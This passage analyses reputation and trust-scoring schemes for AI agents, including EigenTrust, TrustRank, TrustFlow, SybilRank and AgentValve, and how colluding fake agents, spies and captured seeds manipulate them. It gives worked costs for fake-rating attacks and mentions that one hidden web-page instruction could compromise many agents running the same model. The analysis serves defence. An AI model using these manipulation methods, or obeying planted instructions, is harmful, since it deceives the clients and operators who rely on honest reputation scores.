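Shared funding is only an indirect sign of common control. If a hundred strangers withdraw currency from the same exchange, their wallets may all have the same first funder. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts as funders when they flag reviewers, but they don't mention excluding exchange wallets. A platform that pays its users' first fees could also make honest reviewers look like a cluster. The method can miss fakes too, because a careful attacker can fund each wallet from a different source. The true share of Sybils could therefore be higher or lower than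 the share in the table.

When one address writes most of the feedback, that doesn't prove an attack. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found that a single address wrote 645 of the 980 feedback records about the first 10,000 agents. The address could belong to a manipulator or to a service that checks whether agents are online, and Liu says his screening flags don't settle whether anyone acted maliciously.

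Xiong and colleagues also didn't measure whether anyone lost money by relying on a manipulated score. Their case against the registry doesn't depend on showing such losses, or even on the Sybil flags being correct. If every flagged reviewer were honest, the ratings would still use mixed scales, nearly all the feedback would still lack evidence, and one cheap rating would still push the median agent over the threshold.

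### Remedies against fakery

Xiong and colleagues propose several changes to the standard but haven't implemented or tested them. The simplest is to fix a unit and a range for each tag, so that an average at least combines comparable ratings. The others are meant to make fake ratings less effective or more expensive.

**Median scores.** Suppose an agent has twenty honest ratings of 60, and an attacker adds five ratings of 100. The mean rises to 68, while the median stays at 60. The attacker has to outnumber the honest raters to control the median, but that is little obstacle with fees this low. On Base, 21 fake ratings would raise the median to 100 for less than six cents. For an agent with four honest ratings, five fakes are enough.

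**Caps per owner.** A median needs a limit on how many ratings one party can contribute. A cap per wallet stops only the crudest abuse, such as one reviewer on Base rating the same agent 1,181 times. Xiong and colleagues therefore want to group wallets by shared funding or verified identity, cap each group's influence, and extend the ban on rating one's own agent to every wallet in the owner's group. If the 21 fakes in the example count as one rater, the median goes back to 60.

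However, the cap works only as well as the grouping. A hundred honest customers of one exchange could end up sharing a single vote, while an attacker who hides the source of the funds keeps all 21 votes. The cap also doesn't stop bought ratings, because those raters do have different owners.

Letting reviewers declare a payment doesn't help. On Base, 770 records declared one, and 92.6% of them came from flagged reviewers, the same rate as for records without evidence. The contract would have to verify that the money reached the rated agent's wallet before the reviewer wrote the feedback. Even then, an owner could fund a second wallet, hire their own agent and get the money back. If the payment goes through a platform that keeps 5%, a fake $10 job costs the owner 50 cents. That is about 185 times the current price of a rating on Base, so verification would help a lot against mass-produced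 fakes. But 50 cents is still cheap if the rating wins a large contract. An owner could also buy a rating from a real customer by refunding their payment.

**Costly feedback.** More influential ratings could cost more to leave. Raters might put down a deposit that they lose if someone successfully disputes the rating, or their ratings might count for more if they have paid more for services. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, researchers who propose making identities costly usually hope to discourage attacks, not to prevent them. But a deposit may deter honest clients, who gain little from leaving a rating, while a fraudster can treat it as an advertising expense. Weighting ratings by payments avoids the deposit but gives the richest clients the most say.

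I think verified payments and caps per owner, combined with a median, would make the attacks in this data considerably harder. They would do very little to bring the scores closer to human judgment. For example, five AI raters score the translation agent at about 90, while its human clients score it at 60. If the five raters have separate owners, have all paid for a translation and have each put down a deposit, they pass every check, and the median of their ratings is still about 90.

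Two of the remedies can involve people. If human experts decide the disputes, a rater can lose its deposit for departing from human judgment, but only on items that somebody disputes. Five raters who like the same polished prose have no reason to dispute one another's ratings. Verified identity could establish that a real person is behind each wallet, but that person may never have read the translation and may have left the rating to an agent.

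## Pre-trusted nodes and how trust spreads from them

Max-flow and PathRank both measure trust from a chosen starting point. Several recent proposals for AI agents build on a different rule, in which each participant divides the trust it receives among the participants it rates well. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed this rule in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003) for file-sharing networks, where members, called peers, downloaded files directly from one another. Some peers deliberately offered fake files.

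EigenTrust assumes that trust is transitive. A peer that has supplied good files is probably honest in its ratings too, so other peers should trust both its files and its opinion of other peers. But doing good work and judging others' work are different abilities. EigenTrust uses a seed mainly as a judge, and a seed that people vetted for its work may judge poorly.

### How EigenTrust computes a score

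Each participant i first gives every other participant j a local rating s_ij, which is the number of satisfactory transactions i has had with j minus the number of unsatisfactory ones. If H has had 12 good jobs and 2 bad ones from A, 11 good and 1 bad from B, and 1 good and 4 bad from M1, then H's local ratings of them are 10, 10 and −3.

The next step is to normalise the ratings. Negative ratings become zero, and each remaining rating is divided by the total of the rater's positive ratings:

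c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0)

H therefore gives 10/20 = 0.5 to A, 0.5 to B and nothing to M1. Because every rater has a total of 1 to give, M2 can't help M1 more by rating it a million instead of 100. But normalising loses information. M1, which did bad work for H, now looks the same as M2, which H has never met. And the equal ratings of A and B don't show whether both are excellent or both mediocre.

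The rule then weights each rating by the rater's own score. If t_i is the score of participant i, the score of j is the sum of c_ij × t_i over all raters. With the normalised ratings in a matrix C, this is t = Cᵀt. The definition is circular, since the scores depend on the scores, so the computer starts with a guess and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores stop changing. (The result is an eigenvector of Cᵀ, hence the name.)

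This can go wrong if some participants rate only one another. If all the trust starts at M1, it moves to M2 in the first round, back to M1 in the second, and so on forever. Kamvar and colleagues therefore send a fixed share of the trust back to the seeds in every round:

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + a·p

Here a is the restart weight, and p specifies how the returned trust is divided. With four seeds, p is usually 1/4 for each of them and 0 for everyone else. The restart also guarantees that the scores settle. According to Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, each round multiplies the remaining error by at most 1 − a. With a = 0.15, 29 rounds are always enough to cut the error a hundredfold. The scores can settle much faster in practice, and in a simulated network of 1,000 peers they did so in fewer than ten rounds.

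### The random walk and the seeds' three jobs

The formula also describes a random walk among the participants. At each step, the walker follows the current participant's ratings with probability 1 − a and jumps to a randomly chosen seed with probability a. When it follows H's ratings, it is equally likely to go to A or B. A participant's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. Colluders who rate only one another can trap the walker, but with a = 0.15 it escapes after 6.7 steps on average.

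*The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) had already used such a walker to rank web pages. *Scaling Personalized Web Search* describes personalised PageRank, in which the walker jumps back to pages a particular user prefers, such as their bookmarks, so the ranking reflects that user's view of the web. EigenTrust is personalised PageRank with ratings in place of links and seeds in place of bookmarks.

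The calculation uses the seeds in three ways. The first round starts from them, which usually makes the scores settle faster. They also receive the trust of any participant that has no positive ratings to give. If A rates a newcomer that hasn't rated anyone yet, the newcomer's trust goes back to H, because it would otherwise drop out of the calculation. Finally, the restart returns trust to the seeds in every round, which breaks up groups of colluders. The restart works only if no seed belongs to such a group, so Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing very few seeds, such as the network's designers.

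### A closed ring of colluders

In the five-member network, H divides its trust equally between A and B. A and B rate only each other, and so do M1 and M2. The restart weight is 0.15.

Suppose first that nobody has vetted anyone, so p gives each of the five participants 0.2. Let S be the combined score of M1 and M2. Nobody else rates them and they rate nobody else, so they keep 85% of their trust from one round to the next and gain only their 40% share of the restart:

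S = 0.85 S + 0.15 × 0.4, and therefore S = 0.4

The same calculation works for any closed group. If S is the group's share of all trust and p_S is its share of the restart, then S = (1 − a)S + a·p_S, which simplifies to S = p_S. The group's share of trust is therefore set by p, regardless of the restart weight a or how its members rate one another. If M1 and M2 add eight fake identities and p is uniform, the colluders make up ten of the thirteen participants and hold 10/13 of all trust.

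If p puts everything on H, the colluders' share of the restart is 0, so their score is also 0, and more fakes can't change that. H gets 0.15, because nobody rates it. A and B have the same score, x, and each receives half of what H passes on plus everything the other passes on:

x = 0.85 × (0.5 × 0.15 + x), and therefore x = 0.425

| Who receives the restart | H | A | B | All colluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
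| All five participants equally | 0.03 | 0.285 | 0.285 | 0.40 |
| All thirteen equally, after eight more fakes | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Only H | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0 |

The colluders can also concentrate their trust. If the eight fakes in the second row all rate M1, while M1 and M2 still rate each other, M1 alone gets 0.36, more than three times as much as A.

EigenTrust without vetted seeds can be worse than no reputation system. Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent network with a group of colluders. Attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time when agents chose partners at random, 23.0% with EigenTrust and a uniform restart, and 3.9% with EigenTrust and a fixed set of honest seeds.

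The scores are shares of a fixed total, so they can't be compared with the thresholds from the first section, such as 0.95 for moving money. In a network of 10,000 agents, the average score is 0.0001. A delegator could instead require an agent to rank in the top 5%, but it still wouldn't know whether people would consider those agents good enough.

### Tests against different attackers

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on a simulated file-sharing network. Their standard version had 60 good peers, 3 seeds and 42 malicious peers, though the number and behaviour of the malicious peers varied between experiments. Good peers passed on a fake file by mistake 5% of the time. When several peers offered a file, the downloader usually chose among them with probabilities proportional to their scores. There was a 10% chance that it would instead choose a peer with a score of zero, so that newcomers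 could build a reputation.

| Threat model | What the attackers do | Result with EigenTrust |
|---|---|---|
| A: lone attackers | Send only fake files and rate up any peer that sends them a fake | About 10% of downloads are fake |
| B: collective | Send only fake files and rate one another highly from the start | About 10% are fake |
| C: camouflage | Like B, but also send some good files | At worst 28% are fake, when half the attackers' files are good |
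| D: spies | Some attackers send only good files and give all their trust to others that send only fakes | 500 good uploads buy about 5,000 fake downloads, twice as many as under C |
| E: throwaway identities | Send one fake file, disconnect and return under a new name | Attackers can dominate the downloads reserved for unknown peers |
| F: rare viruses | Send one infected file in every hundred | No protection |

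Kamvar and colleagues simulated the first four attacks and discussed E and F without simulating them. The reputation system succeeded most clearly against the collective. When 40% of the peers belonged to it, about 87% of downloads were fake without the system and about 10% with it. They attribute this drop to the seeds, and say that the colluders' scores rise sharply when there are no seeds.

Kamvar and colleagues also claim that EigenTrust works well even when a malicious collective makes up 70% of the network, or 147 attackers against 63 good peers. As in the ring calculation, a group's size doesn't help it if the seeds' trust never reaches it. But the claim depends on someone computing the scores correctly. In the decentralised version, other peers compute each peer's score and settle disagreements by majority vote, and Kamvar and colleagues say that a collective of more than 40% could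 interfere with the result. This matters less for AI agents if their ratings are public, as they are under ERC-8004, because anyone can then repeat the calculation.

The simulation also shows that a high score can come from luck. In one test, all twenty peers were good and everyone downloaded from the peer with the highest score. One peer served nearly every request it could answer, but which peer did so changed from run to run. When downloaders chose in proportion to the scores, the corresponding peer served only 8% of requests. A network that always hires the highest-scoring agent may therefore reward an early lead more than better work.

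Spies are the hardest case in the table for a method based on transitive trust, because they do good work and lie about others. *Applicability of Trust Management Algorithm in C2C services* (2023) tested EigenTrust in a simulated marketplace where consumers trade with one another. The scores of lone attackers fell close to zero. When attackers had help from spies, the attackers' scores didn't fall at the start of the attack and soon rose rapidly. Normal users rated the spies highly for their honest service, and the spies passed that trust on to the attackers.

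### Good work and good judgment

The formula uses a single number, t, both to recommend an agent for work and to decide how much its ratings count. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) state the assumption behind this in *EigenBench*, a method in which language models judge one another's answers by a written set of values, such as kindness, and EigenTrust combines the verdicts without any seeds. They assume that a model whose behaviour fits the values better is also a better judge of whether others' behaviour does. They doubt that this is true of every trait, because although kind models are probably better at recognising kindness, plain-spoken models may not be better at recognising plain speech.

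Chang and colleagues report that the method's results agree closely with human judgments of the same models. It also recovered the models' ranking on GPQA, a set of science questions, without access to the answers. This is encouraging but doesn't prove the premise, because a plain average of the same verdicts might produce a similar ranking. The researchers also chose a fixed set of models, so nobody could add fakes. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors, so giving the best performers more weight may leave the network with fewer independent verdicts.

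Even a seed with perfect judgment directly controls only a small part of the result. In the five-member network, 15% of the trust stays with H, and H's ratings determine where 0.85 × 0.15 = 12.75% goes. The remaining 72.25% depends on the ratings of A and B, whom no person has vetted. If both overrate polished translations, they will pass most of that trust to agents that write them, even though H would not have made that mistake. A restart weight of 0.5 would reduce the share that A and B control to 25%, but less trust would reach good agents several steps away from H.

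The people who vet H should therefore test it as a rater. For example, they could give it 100 translations that experts have already assessed, some of them polished but wrong, and compare its ratings with the experts'. Checking only H's own translations would show that it belongs in the network, but not that trust should start from it.

A seed's endorsement is also specific to a type of work. In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues had attackers build a reputation by generating good code, then move to security reviews and do them badly. With five honest seeds and a single EigenTrust score for all types of work, 37.6% of attacks succeeded, compared with 21.8% when agents were chosen at random. The seeds were right about the attackers' code, but the single score also applied that judgment to security reviews, where it was worthless.

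Scoring each type of work separately brought the figure back to 21.6%, hardly better than random choice. Zhang and colleagues' own method achieved 2.9%. It starts trust from agents that have deposited money or have a good reputation in similar fields, rather than from fixed seeds. It also destroys or freezes an attacker's money when there is proof of fraud. The simulation supplied that proof automatically. In a real network, someone would have to recognise a bad security review, which is the difficult judgment the anchor is supposed to provide.

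### TrustRank and its 178 human-approved sites

The web was an early large test of human-inspected seeds. Spammers were creating thousands of pages that linked to one another to push a site up in search results. Experts could usually recognise these pages as spam, but couldn't inspect the whole web. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) had a person inspect a small number of sites and then let trust spread from the good ones.

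TrustRank uses almost the same formula as EigenTrust. A site divides its trust equally among the sites it links to, and 15% of all trust returns to the seeds in every round. TrustRank relies on the observation that good sites seldom link to bad ones. Spammers still get some links from good sites by posting them on unmoderated message boards, or by publishing something useful so that good sites will link to them.

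Gyöngyi and colleagues wanted seeds from which trust would reach as much of the web as possible, so they looked for sites with many outgoing links, especially to sites that also had many. They did this by running PageRank with every link reversed. Their data covered 31 million sites that the AltaVista search engine had indexed by August 2003, and they narrowed these down in four steps:

1. They ranked all the sites by reversed PageRank and took the top 25,000.
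2. They removed those that no major web directory listed, which left about 7,900. The top of the ranking was full of spam, partly because spammers had copied an entire web directory with all its links.
3. Gyöngyi inspected the first 1,250 of these himself, after watching search-engine experts at work.
4. They kept 178 as seeds. Each had to be free of spam and under the control of an identifiable organisation, such as a university, company or government body, so that it was less likely to deteriorate soon.

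That is about one seed for every 174,000 sites. To evaluate the scores, Gyöngyi classified a separate sample of 1,000 sites, which took weeks. The sample included small and large sites, with more important ones than a random sample would have. Of the 1,000 sites, 748 were usable, and 135 of those were spam.

The team ranked the sites by TrustRank and by ordinary PageRank, then divided each ranking into twenty groups from top to bottom. The top five TrustRank groups contained virtually no spam. In the second-highest PageRank group, almost 20% of the sampled sites were spam. TrustRank moved those spam sites down seven groups on average, while most good sites stayed about where they were.

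TrustRank was much less useful further down the ranking. A cut-off after the tenth group would have kept 55% of the good sites in the sample, and 86% of the sites it kept would have been good, only slightly more than the 82% in the whole sample. More than 13 million sites had no incoming links, so they all received a trust score of zero, whether good or bad. In a network of AI agents, a low score would likewise often mean only that trust from the seeds hasn't reached the agent yet.

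Gyöngyi inspected each site's content and also looked at the sites it linked to, which partly tested how well it chose its links. However, he inspected sites selected by the ranking, which favoured those with the most far-reaching links. Gyöngyi and colleagues observe that people often choose links less carefully when a page has many of them. An operator who looks for seeds among the busiest AI raters could have the same problem, because agents that issue many ratings may not examine closely what they rate.

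The same person approved TrustRank's seeds and judged its results. The evaluation shows that one person's verdicts on 1,250 sites can predict his verdicts on others, but not how well TrustRank would have matched a different expert's judgment.

VouchNet, a small review board for AI agents, uses TrustRank to weight reviews, starting from a few verified agents. In its own simulation, a ring of ten colluding accounts raised an agent's plain average by 1.15 stars out of 5 but its weighted score by only 0.29. The weighted score still rose because a review from an unknown account counts for 0.15, while one from the most trusted reviewers counts for 4. Twenty-seven unknown accounts therefore outweigh one of the most trusted reviewers, and VouchNet doesn't require reviewers to sign up. A small minimum weight helps honest newcomers, but it brings back some of the weakness of a uniform restart.

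### TrustFlow and trust by topic

Other researchers have also made trust depend on the topic. Haveliwala (2003), in *Topic-Sensitive PageRank*, computes a separate ranking for each topic, with the walker jumping back to pages on that topic. TrustFlow extends this idea to AI agents. Seliuchenko (2026), in *TrustFlow*, gives each agent a list of numbers, called a vector, instead of a single score. The vector's direction represents the agent's fields of expertise and its length represents how much trust the agent has. The update is

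R_j = α Σ_i w_ij f(R_i, e_ij) + (1 − α)T_j + C_j

R_j is agent j's reputation vector. When agent i hires or calls agent j, e_ij describes the topic of the job, and w_ij is that link's share of i's total outgoing weight. α is 0.85, so the restart weight is 0.15. The function f determines how much of i's trust passes to j. In one version, called projection, only the part that matches the job's topic passes. If i has a reputation of 0.9 in medicine and 0.1 in law, and hires j for legal work, it can pass on at most 0.1, and only in law.

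This deals with part of the problem in Zhang and colleagues' simulation, because trust earned in one field counts for little in another. But within a field, TrustFlow still treats agents that do good work as good judges of other agents. It also infers approval mainly from how often agents work together, with extra weight for paid jobs. If agent i hires agent j once and is disappointed, the job still counts in j's favour unless someone files a complaint.

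The last two terms replace the seeds. T_j, the restart prior, comes from the agent's own public content, weighted by its quality scores and engagement. C_j adds authority from outside the network. Seliuchenko lists six possible sources: engagement with content, the standing of the agent's website, two kinds of economic signal, reputation on other platforms and curated endorsements. The restart doesn't scale down C_j, which enters in full in every round, so C_j can affect the final vector up to 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times as much as a prior of the same size.

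Most of these signals do not anchor reputation to human judgment. AI agents can publish content, read one another's posts and build up reputations on other platforms, so a prior based on engagement may contain no human judgment. Curated endorsements would qualify as a human anchor if people wrote them and agents couldn't alter them. Seliuchenko is affiliated with robutler.ai, an agent company, which has a practical reason to prefer signals it can collect automatically, because a new marketplace has few ratings and vetting agents by hand is slow. The company would be choosing which signals count as authority in a market where it has an interest, though that doesn't make the method wrong.

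Seliuchenko argues that fakes with little content and no outside authority can't gain much trust, because a group's own T and C limit its total reputation. This is correct, and the same principle applies to the closed ring. But the limit protects the network only if T and C are hard to fake. Suppose EigenTrust used such a prior in the five-member network, with H, A and B each earning 1 unit from their content and each fake earning 0.1. Twenty fakes would earn 2 of the 5 units, so a closed ring of them would hold 40% of all trust, as much as M1 and M2 had with a uniform restart.

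Seliuchenko tested TrustFlow on 50 simulated agents, two of them malicious, in eight fields. Only 70 of the 682 links between agents had a visible topic. He entered ten search queries and counted how many of the top five agents for each query worked in the right field. Without an attack, 78% did. A ring of two medical agents that rated each other reduced this to 74%. The other three attacks did not reduce it.

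These results don't show much about trust. With ten queries and five results each, a drop of four percentage points is two results out of fifty. More importantly, an agent counted as a correct result if its field matched the query, even if it was dishonest or did bad work, so a malicious finance agent at the top of a finance search would have counted as a success. This may be why a ring of five colluding finance agents appeared to improve the results from 78% to 80%.

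Two of the attacks also sent trust away from the attackers. The malicious agents made many calls to well-connected agents, but in TrustFlow a call passes trust from the caller to the agent it calls. The two malicious agents ranked 39th and 42nd out of 50, which is somewhat reassuring, but a harder test would have had them do good work until honest agents called them.

TrustFlow's topic vectors could still be useful with a different starting point. An operator could set T to zero for every agent that people haven't vetted, and allow only human endorsements in C. Each of the eight fields would then need at least one seed of its own, because a vetted doctor can't vouch for lawyers. Vetting would take roughly eight times as much work as for a single field, and every new field would add more.

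## How much trust can leak to dishonest agents

With H as the only seed, M1 and M2 received no trust because nobody outside their ring rated them. Suppose B now hires M1, is pleased with the work and gives M1 10% of its trust, with the other 90% still going to A. B's rating of M1 is an attack edge, a favourable rating from an honest participant to a dishonest one. At a restart weight of 0.15, this rating raises the colluders' combined share of all trust from 0 to 0.19.

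### Why a small leak grows

Let S be the colluders' share and I the trust that flows in from outside in each round. M1 and M2 rate only each other, so they lose trust only through the restart:

S = (1 − a)S + I, and therefore S = I/a

With a = 0.15, each unit of trust that enters the ring stays for 6.7 rounds on average, while new trust keeps arriving. B's score is 0.337, so the inflow is 0.85 × 0.1 × 0.337 = 0.0287 per round, and the ring's total trust is 0.0287/0.15 = 0.19. More fake identities wouldn't raise this total because they wouldn't change the inflow.

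A higher restart weight drains the ring faster, but it also keeps trust closer to the seed:

| Restart weight | H | A | B | Colluders | Trust that travels at least five steps from H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 77% |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 44% |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 17% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 3% |

Doubling the weight from 0.15 to 0.30 cuts the colluders' share by more than half. But H itself then holds 0.30, and much less trust reaches an honest agent five endorsements away. The restart in effect penalizes distance from the seed as if it were a sign of dishonesty. This is unfair to honest newcomers and does little against a colluder endorsed by a well-placed agent.

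In *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (2012), Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues ran EigenTrust on a simulated social network of 10,000 honest users, with five seeds and 10,000 attack edges. After they adjusted for each user's number of links, a few users near the seeds had very high scores, but more than 9,400 of the honest users scored too low to be told apart from the fakes.

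### Schemes that limit what an attack edge can carry

Several schemes try to guarantee that damage grows only with the number of attack edges, however many fakes are behind them. An early one came from Advogato, a website where free-software developers certified one another. Its creator, Raph Levien, gave each account a capacity that shrank with its distance from the seeds. Trust flowed along the certificates, and each accepted account used up one unit and could pass on the rest. If someone fools an account with a capacity of 12, that account can let in at most 11 dishonest accounts, even if it certifies a thousand. The total number of dishonest accounts accepted therefore can't exceed the combined spare capacity of the fooled ones. This mathematical guarantee is useful only if the fooled accounts are few and mostly far from the seeds.

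**SybilGuard.** Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006), in *SybilGuard*, designed a check that any participant can run on a stranger without a central authority. The links are real-life ties between people, such as colleagues or relatives, who agree on a secret key by phone or in some other way outside the network. The check works as follows:

1. Each participant fixes a rule that pairs every incoming link with a different outgoing link. The first step of a route then determines all the later ones.
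2. The verifier and the stranger each trace routes of w steps.
3. The verifier accepts the stranger if enough of their routes cross.

Routes from the fakes can reach an honest verifier's route only through an attack edge. Two routes that take the same link in the same direction never separate, so all the fakes' routes that come through one attack edge reach the crossing by the same link. The pairing rule allows at most w distinct routes to arrive through that link. If there are g attack edges, a verifier therefore accepts at most g × w fakes, with high probability.

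For a million participants, w is about 2,000, so one attack edge can admit about that many fakes. In the simulations, honest participants accepted all but a few percent of one another. The guarantee also requires the honest network to be fast-mixing, meaning that a random walk's position soon becomes nearly independent of where it started. A network of cliques with few links between them would fail this condition. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues later introduced a successor, SybilLimit, and conceded that SybilGuard can accept a large number of fakes.

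**SybilRank**, Cao and colleagues' method, uses seeds like EigenTrust but has no restart. Trust starts at the seeds, spreads along mutual friendships for about log n rounds, where n is the number of users, and stops before much of it has crossed the few attack edges. SybilRank then divides each user's trust by their number of friends and ranks everyone by the result. If the honest network is fast-mixing and the attack edges fall at random, the number of fakes that outrank honest users is at most of order g log n, where g is the number of attack edges.

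In most of the simulated attacks, EigenTrust's error rates were at least 20% higher than SybilRank's. But on a sample of 10,000 Facebook users with 5,000 fakes and 1,500 attack edges, SybilRank ranked a random honest user above a random fake only 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The most convincing test of SybilRank was on Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users. Staff were checking accounts that other users had reported, and only about 5% of those were fake. Of the 200,000 accounts SybilRank ranked lowest, about 90% were fake, according to manual checks of random samples. Cao and colleagues estimate that finding those 180,000 fakes would take staff about 570 hours with SybilRank and 10,300 hours by checking user reports. Above the lowest 200,000, the proportion of fakes fell abruptly to about 50% and then 10%, because fakes that had befriended many real users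 ranked higher.

SybilRank uses mutual links, but one AI agent can rate another without being rated back. If an operator treated every rating as a two-way link, M1 could create an attack edge just by praising A. The operator would have to count only pairs that have rated each other well.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, October 2026), a design for AI agents, limits the money at risk instead of the number of fakes. Each link of trust has a capacity in money. A client can pay an agent only if the paths of trust between them have enough free capacity, and the payment reserves that capacity until the client gives feedback. Good feedback releases the reserved capacity and adds a direct link worth the amount paid, while bad feedback destroys the reserved capacity.

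As under max-flow, anything that reaches the colluders must pass through an attack edge. Because payments also reserve capacity, the total that honest clients can lose at any moment is at most the combined capacity of the attack edges. If there are two attack edges with a capacity of $10 each, the limit is $20 for all the colluders together. The guarantee assumes that the seeds, which the paper calls TrustRoots, are honest.

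Zhang and colleagues added up to 10,000 fakes to their test networks, and the amount at risk stayed the same. Under two rules that simply summed good feedback, the amount grew 10,000-fold. This confirms that the program follows the mathematics. The test doesn't show how much capacity attackers could win from real clients, because the researchers fixed the capacity of the attack edges in advance.

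Limiting how much trust can leak also reduces how many payments AgentValve can approve. On a network of 1,055 participants built from Ethereum payments, it could approve only half of the sampled payments, which were about $12 or less, even when it allowed paths of ten steps. For 44% of the sampled payments, the network had too little trust for any path-finding method to succeed. On much denser artificial networks, nearly all payments went through.

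The limit also covers only a single moment, so losses can add up over time. Suppose a client's link to M1 has a capacity of $100, and M1 sells it a bad translation for $100. If the client doesn't notice and leaves no feedback, the capacity comes back after a timeout and M1 can cheat the client again. If the client likes the translation, the client adds another $100 of capacity. Raters that share a taste for polished but wrong work would therefore raise the limit with every purchase.

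### Are attack edges rare among AI agents?

All of these guarantees become weak or useless if there are many attack edges. *SybilGuard* reasonably assumes there are few, because a fraudster must win over real people one at a time, which is hard to do at scale. This doesn't always hold, even among people. *Íntegro* (2015), a later method for detecting fake accounts, starts from the observation that attackers can befriend many real users with simple social engineering.

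AI agents are probably easier to fool in bulk than people are. They may rate thousands of strangers a day, and a trick that works on one agent will often work on every agent that runs the same model. Changing the model may not help much, since all five models in Laurito and colleagues' experiment preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to human-written ones.

SybilGuard's guarantee stops being useful even when mistaken endorsements are rare. With a million honest agents and w = 2,000, the limit on accepted fakes reaches a million at 500 attack edges, or one mistaken endorsement for every 2,000 honest agents.

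EigenTrust has no such threshold, but shared mistakes hurt it too. If A also gives 10% of its trust to M1, the colluders' share rises from 0.19 to 0.31. The share is the same in a network of any size if every honest agent apart from the seeds gives 10% of its trust to the ring.

Attackers can also take over honest agents. Yu and colleagues say that SybilGuard protects less well against compromised users, who already have friends in the network, and that it doesn't help once an adversary has compromised a large fraction of the network. Compromising that many people would take a huge effort, but if the agents run the same model, one hidden instruction in a web page might be enough.

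One fix is to trust gullible participants less. *Íntegro* predicts which users are likely to accept fake friends and gives their links less weight. Its guarantee requires only that these predictions be better than random, and it ranked users on Tuenti significantly better than SybilRank did. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes Facebook's SybilEdge, which uses differences in how people respond to friend requests from fake and real users. SybilEdge was good at detecting new fake accounts, even when they had sent only a few requests.

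A network could do something similar by sending its raters work that people know is bad and reducing the influence of those that praise it. But this works only if some raters are more gullible than others. If they all praise the same bad translation, their weights fall equally and trust flows as before.

### Choosing the seeds

Kamvar and colleagues recommend very few seeds, to reduce the risk of choosing a colluder. Cao and colleagues prefer many, so that one bad choice does less harm. If each vetted seed independently has a 2% chance of being dishonest, a network with one seed has a 2% chance of giving colluders all the initial trust. With 50 seeds, there is a 64% chance that at least one is dishonest, but each bad seed controls only 2% of the initial trust. In both cases, the expected share of initial trust that goes to dishonest seeds is 2%. Using many seeds makes a small loss likely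 but a disaster very unlikely, which is usually better if the network can vet that many.

The location of the seeds also matters. Choosing the best-connected participants may put all the seeds in the same part of the network. Cao and colleagues simulated five communities of 2,000 users, a core and four others with few links to it. They placed 50 seeds either all in the core or ten in each community. Spreading the seeds out improved the accuracy of all three methods they tested, including EigenTrust.

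To find the communities at Tuenti, they ran a program that groups closely connected users. They then inspected four users in each major community, about 100 in all, and used those who passed as seeds. An operator of an agent network could do the same for each type of work or language. Even if every community has seeds, those seeds may not share its members' views, which a later section discusses.

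**Secret or public seeds.** Attackers who know which agents are seeds can seek endorsements from agents near them. When Cao and colleagues placed 200 attack edges close to a seed, every method lost accuracy, though SybilRank lost the least. Kamvar and colleagues argue that seeds can stay anonymous because only the seeds need to know their status. In their simulations, seeds had above-average scores but rarely the highest, so a high score alone doesn't identify a seed.

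But this secrecy is impossible if the network publishes both the ratings and the exact scores. Anyone who knows the restart weight can rearrange the EigenTrust formula to recover the seeds:

p = (t − (1 − a)Cᵀt) / a

In the five-member network, this gives 0.15/0.15 = 1 for H and 0 for everyone else. A network must therefore choose between secret seeds and scores that outsiders can check. Public scores are probably the better choice, because with secret seeds outsiders couldn't tell whether the operator had added a friend to the seed list.

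**Fixed or rotating seeds.** Attackers have plenty of time to bribe a fixed seed, and if the seed is an AI agent, its operator may replace the model. Rotation limits how long a bad seed can do damage. Suppose a network has vetted 50 seeds, one of which is bad, and uses ten at a time. The bad seed is active a fifth of the time and controls 10% of the initial trust while active, so it controls 2% on average, the same as if all 50 were always active. Rotation reduces the expected damage only if people check the seeds again before each turn and remove the bad ones. Rotation also makes scores jump when nobody's behaviour has changed, and an honest newcomer whose only endorsement comes from H could lose all its trust when H's turn ends.

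### When a seed is compromised

If a closed ring contains a seed, it receives trust through the restart as well as through attack edges. Let p_S be its share of the restart. The earlier equation becomes

S = (1 − a)S + I + a·p_S, and therefore S = I/a + p_S

A ring that captures one of four equal seeds holds at least 25% of all trust, even if no honest participant endorses it. A higher restart weight reduces the trust a ring gains from honest participants' endorsements, but not the trust it gains from captured seeds. If H, the only seed in the five-member network, joins the colluders and rates only them, A and B end up with no trust.

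The guarantees based on attack edges fail here too. Cao and colleagues point out that the number of attack edges does not limit trust that starts among the fakes. AgentValve's guarantee also assumes that every seed is honest. A corrupt seed could give capacity directly to the colluders, even if no honest client made a mistake.

### Good workers that vouch for bad ones

Some colluders can earn trust by doing good work and vouch for the rest, as the spies did in Kamvar and colleagues' simulation. These accomplices belong to the dishonest side, so every good rating they earn from an honest client is an attack edge, even though the client judged their work correctly. The more good work they do, the more attack edges there are, which undermines the assumption that such edges are rare.

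*New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Donato, Paniccia and colleagues, 2007) simulated this attack on a file-sharing network with 100 good peers and five seeds. With EigenTrust alone, 10% of downloads were fake when malicious peers made up 5% of the network, 39% when they made up 25%, and 60% when they made up 70%.

Their most successful repair adds two scores based on complaints. A peer's badness is the sum of the complaints about it, each weighted by the complainer's trust score. Its dishonesty is the total badness of the peers it has endorsed. Suppose B is an accomplice that does good work but endorses M1, and A, whose trust score is 0.32, complains only about M1. M1 then has a badness of 0.32. B has a badness of 0 because nobody complains about its work, but a dishonesty of 0.32 because it endorsed M1.

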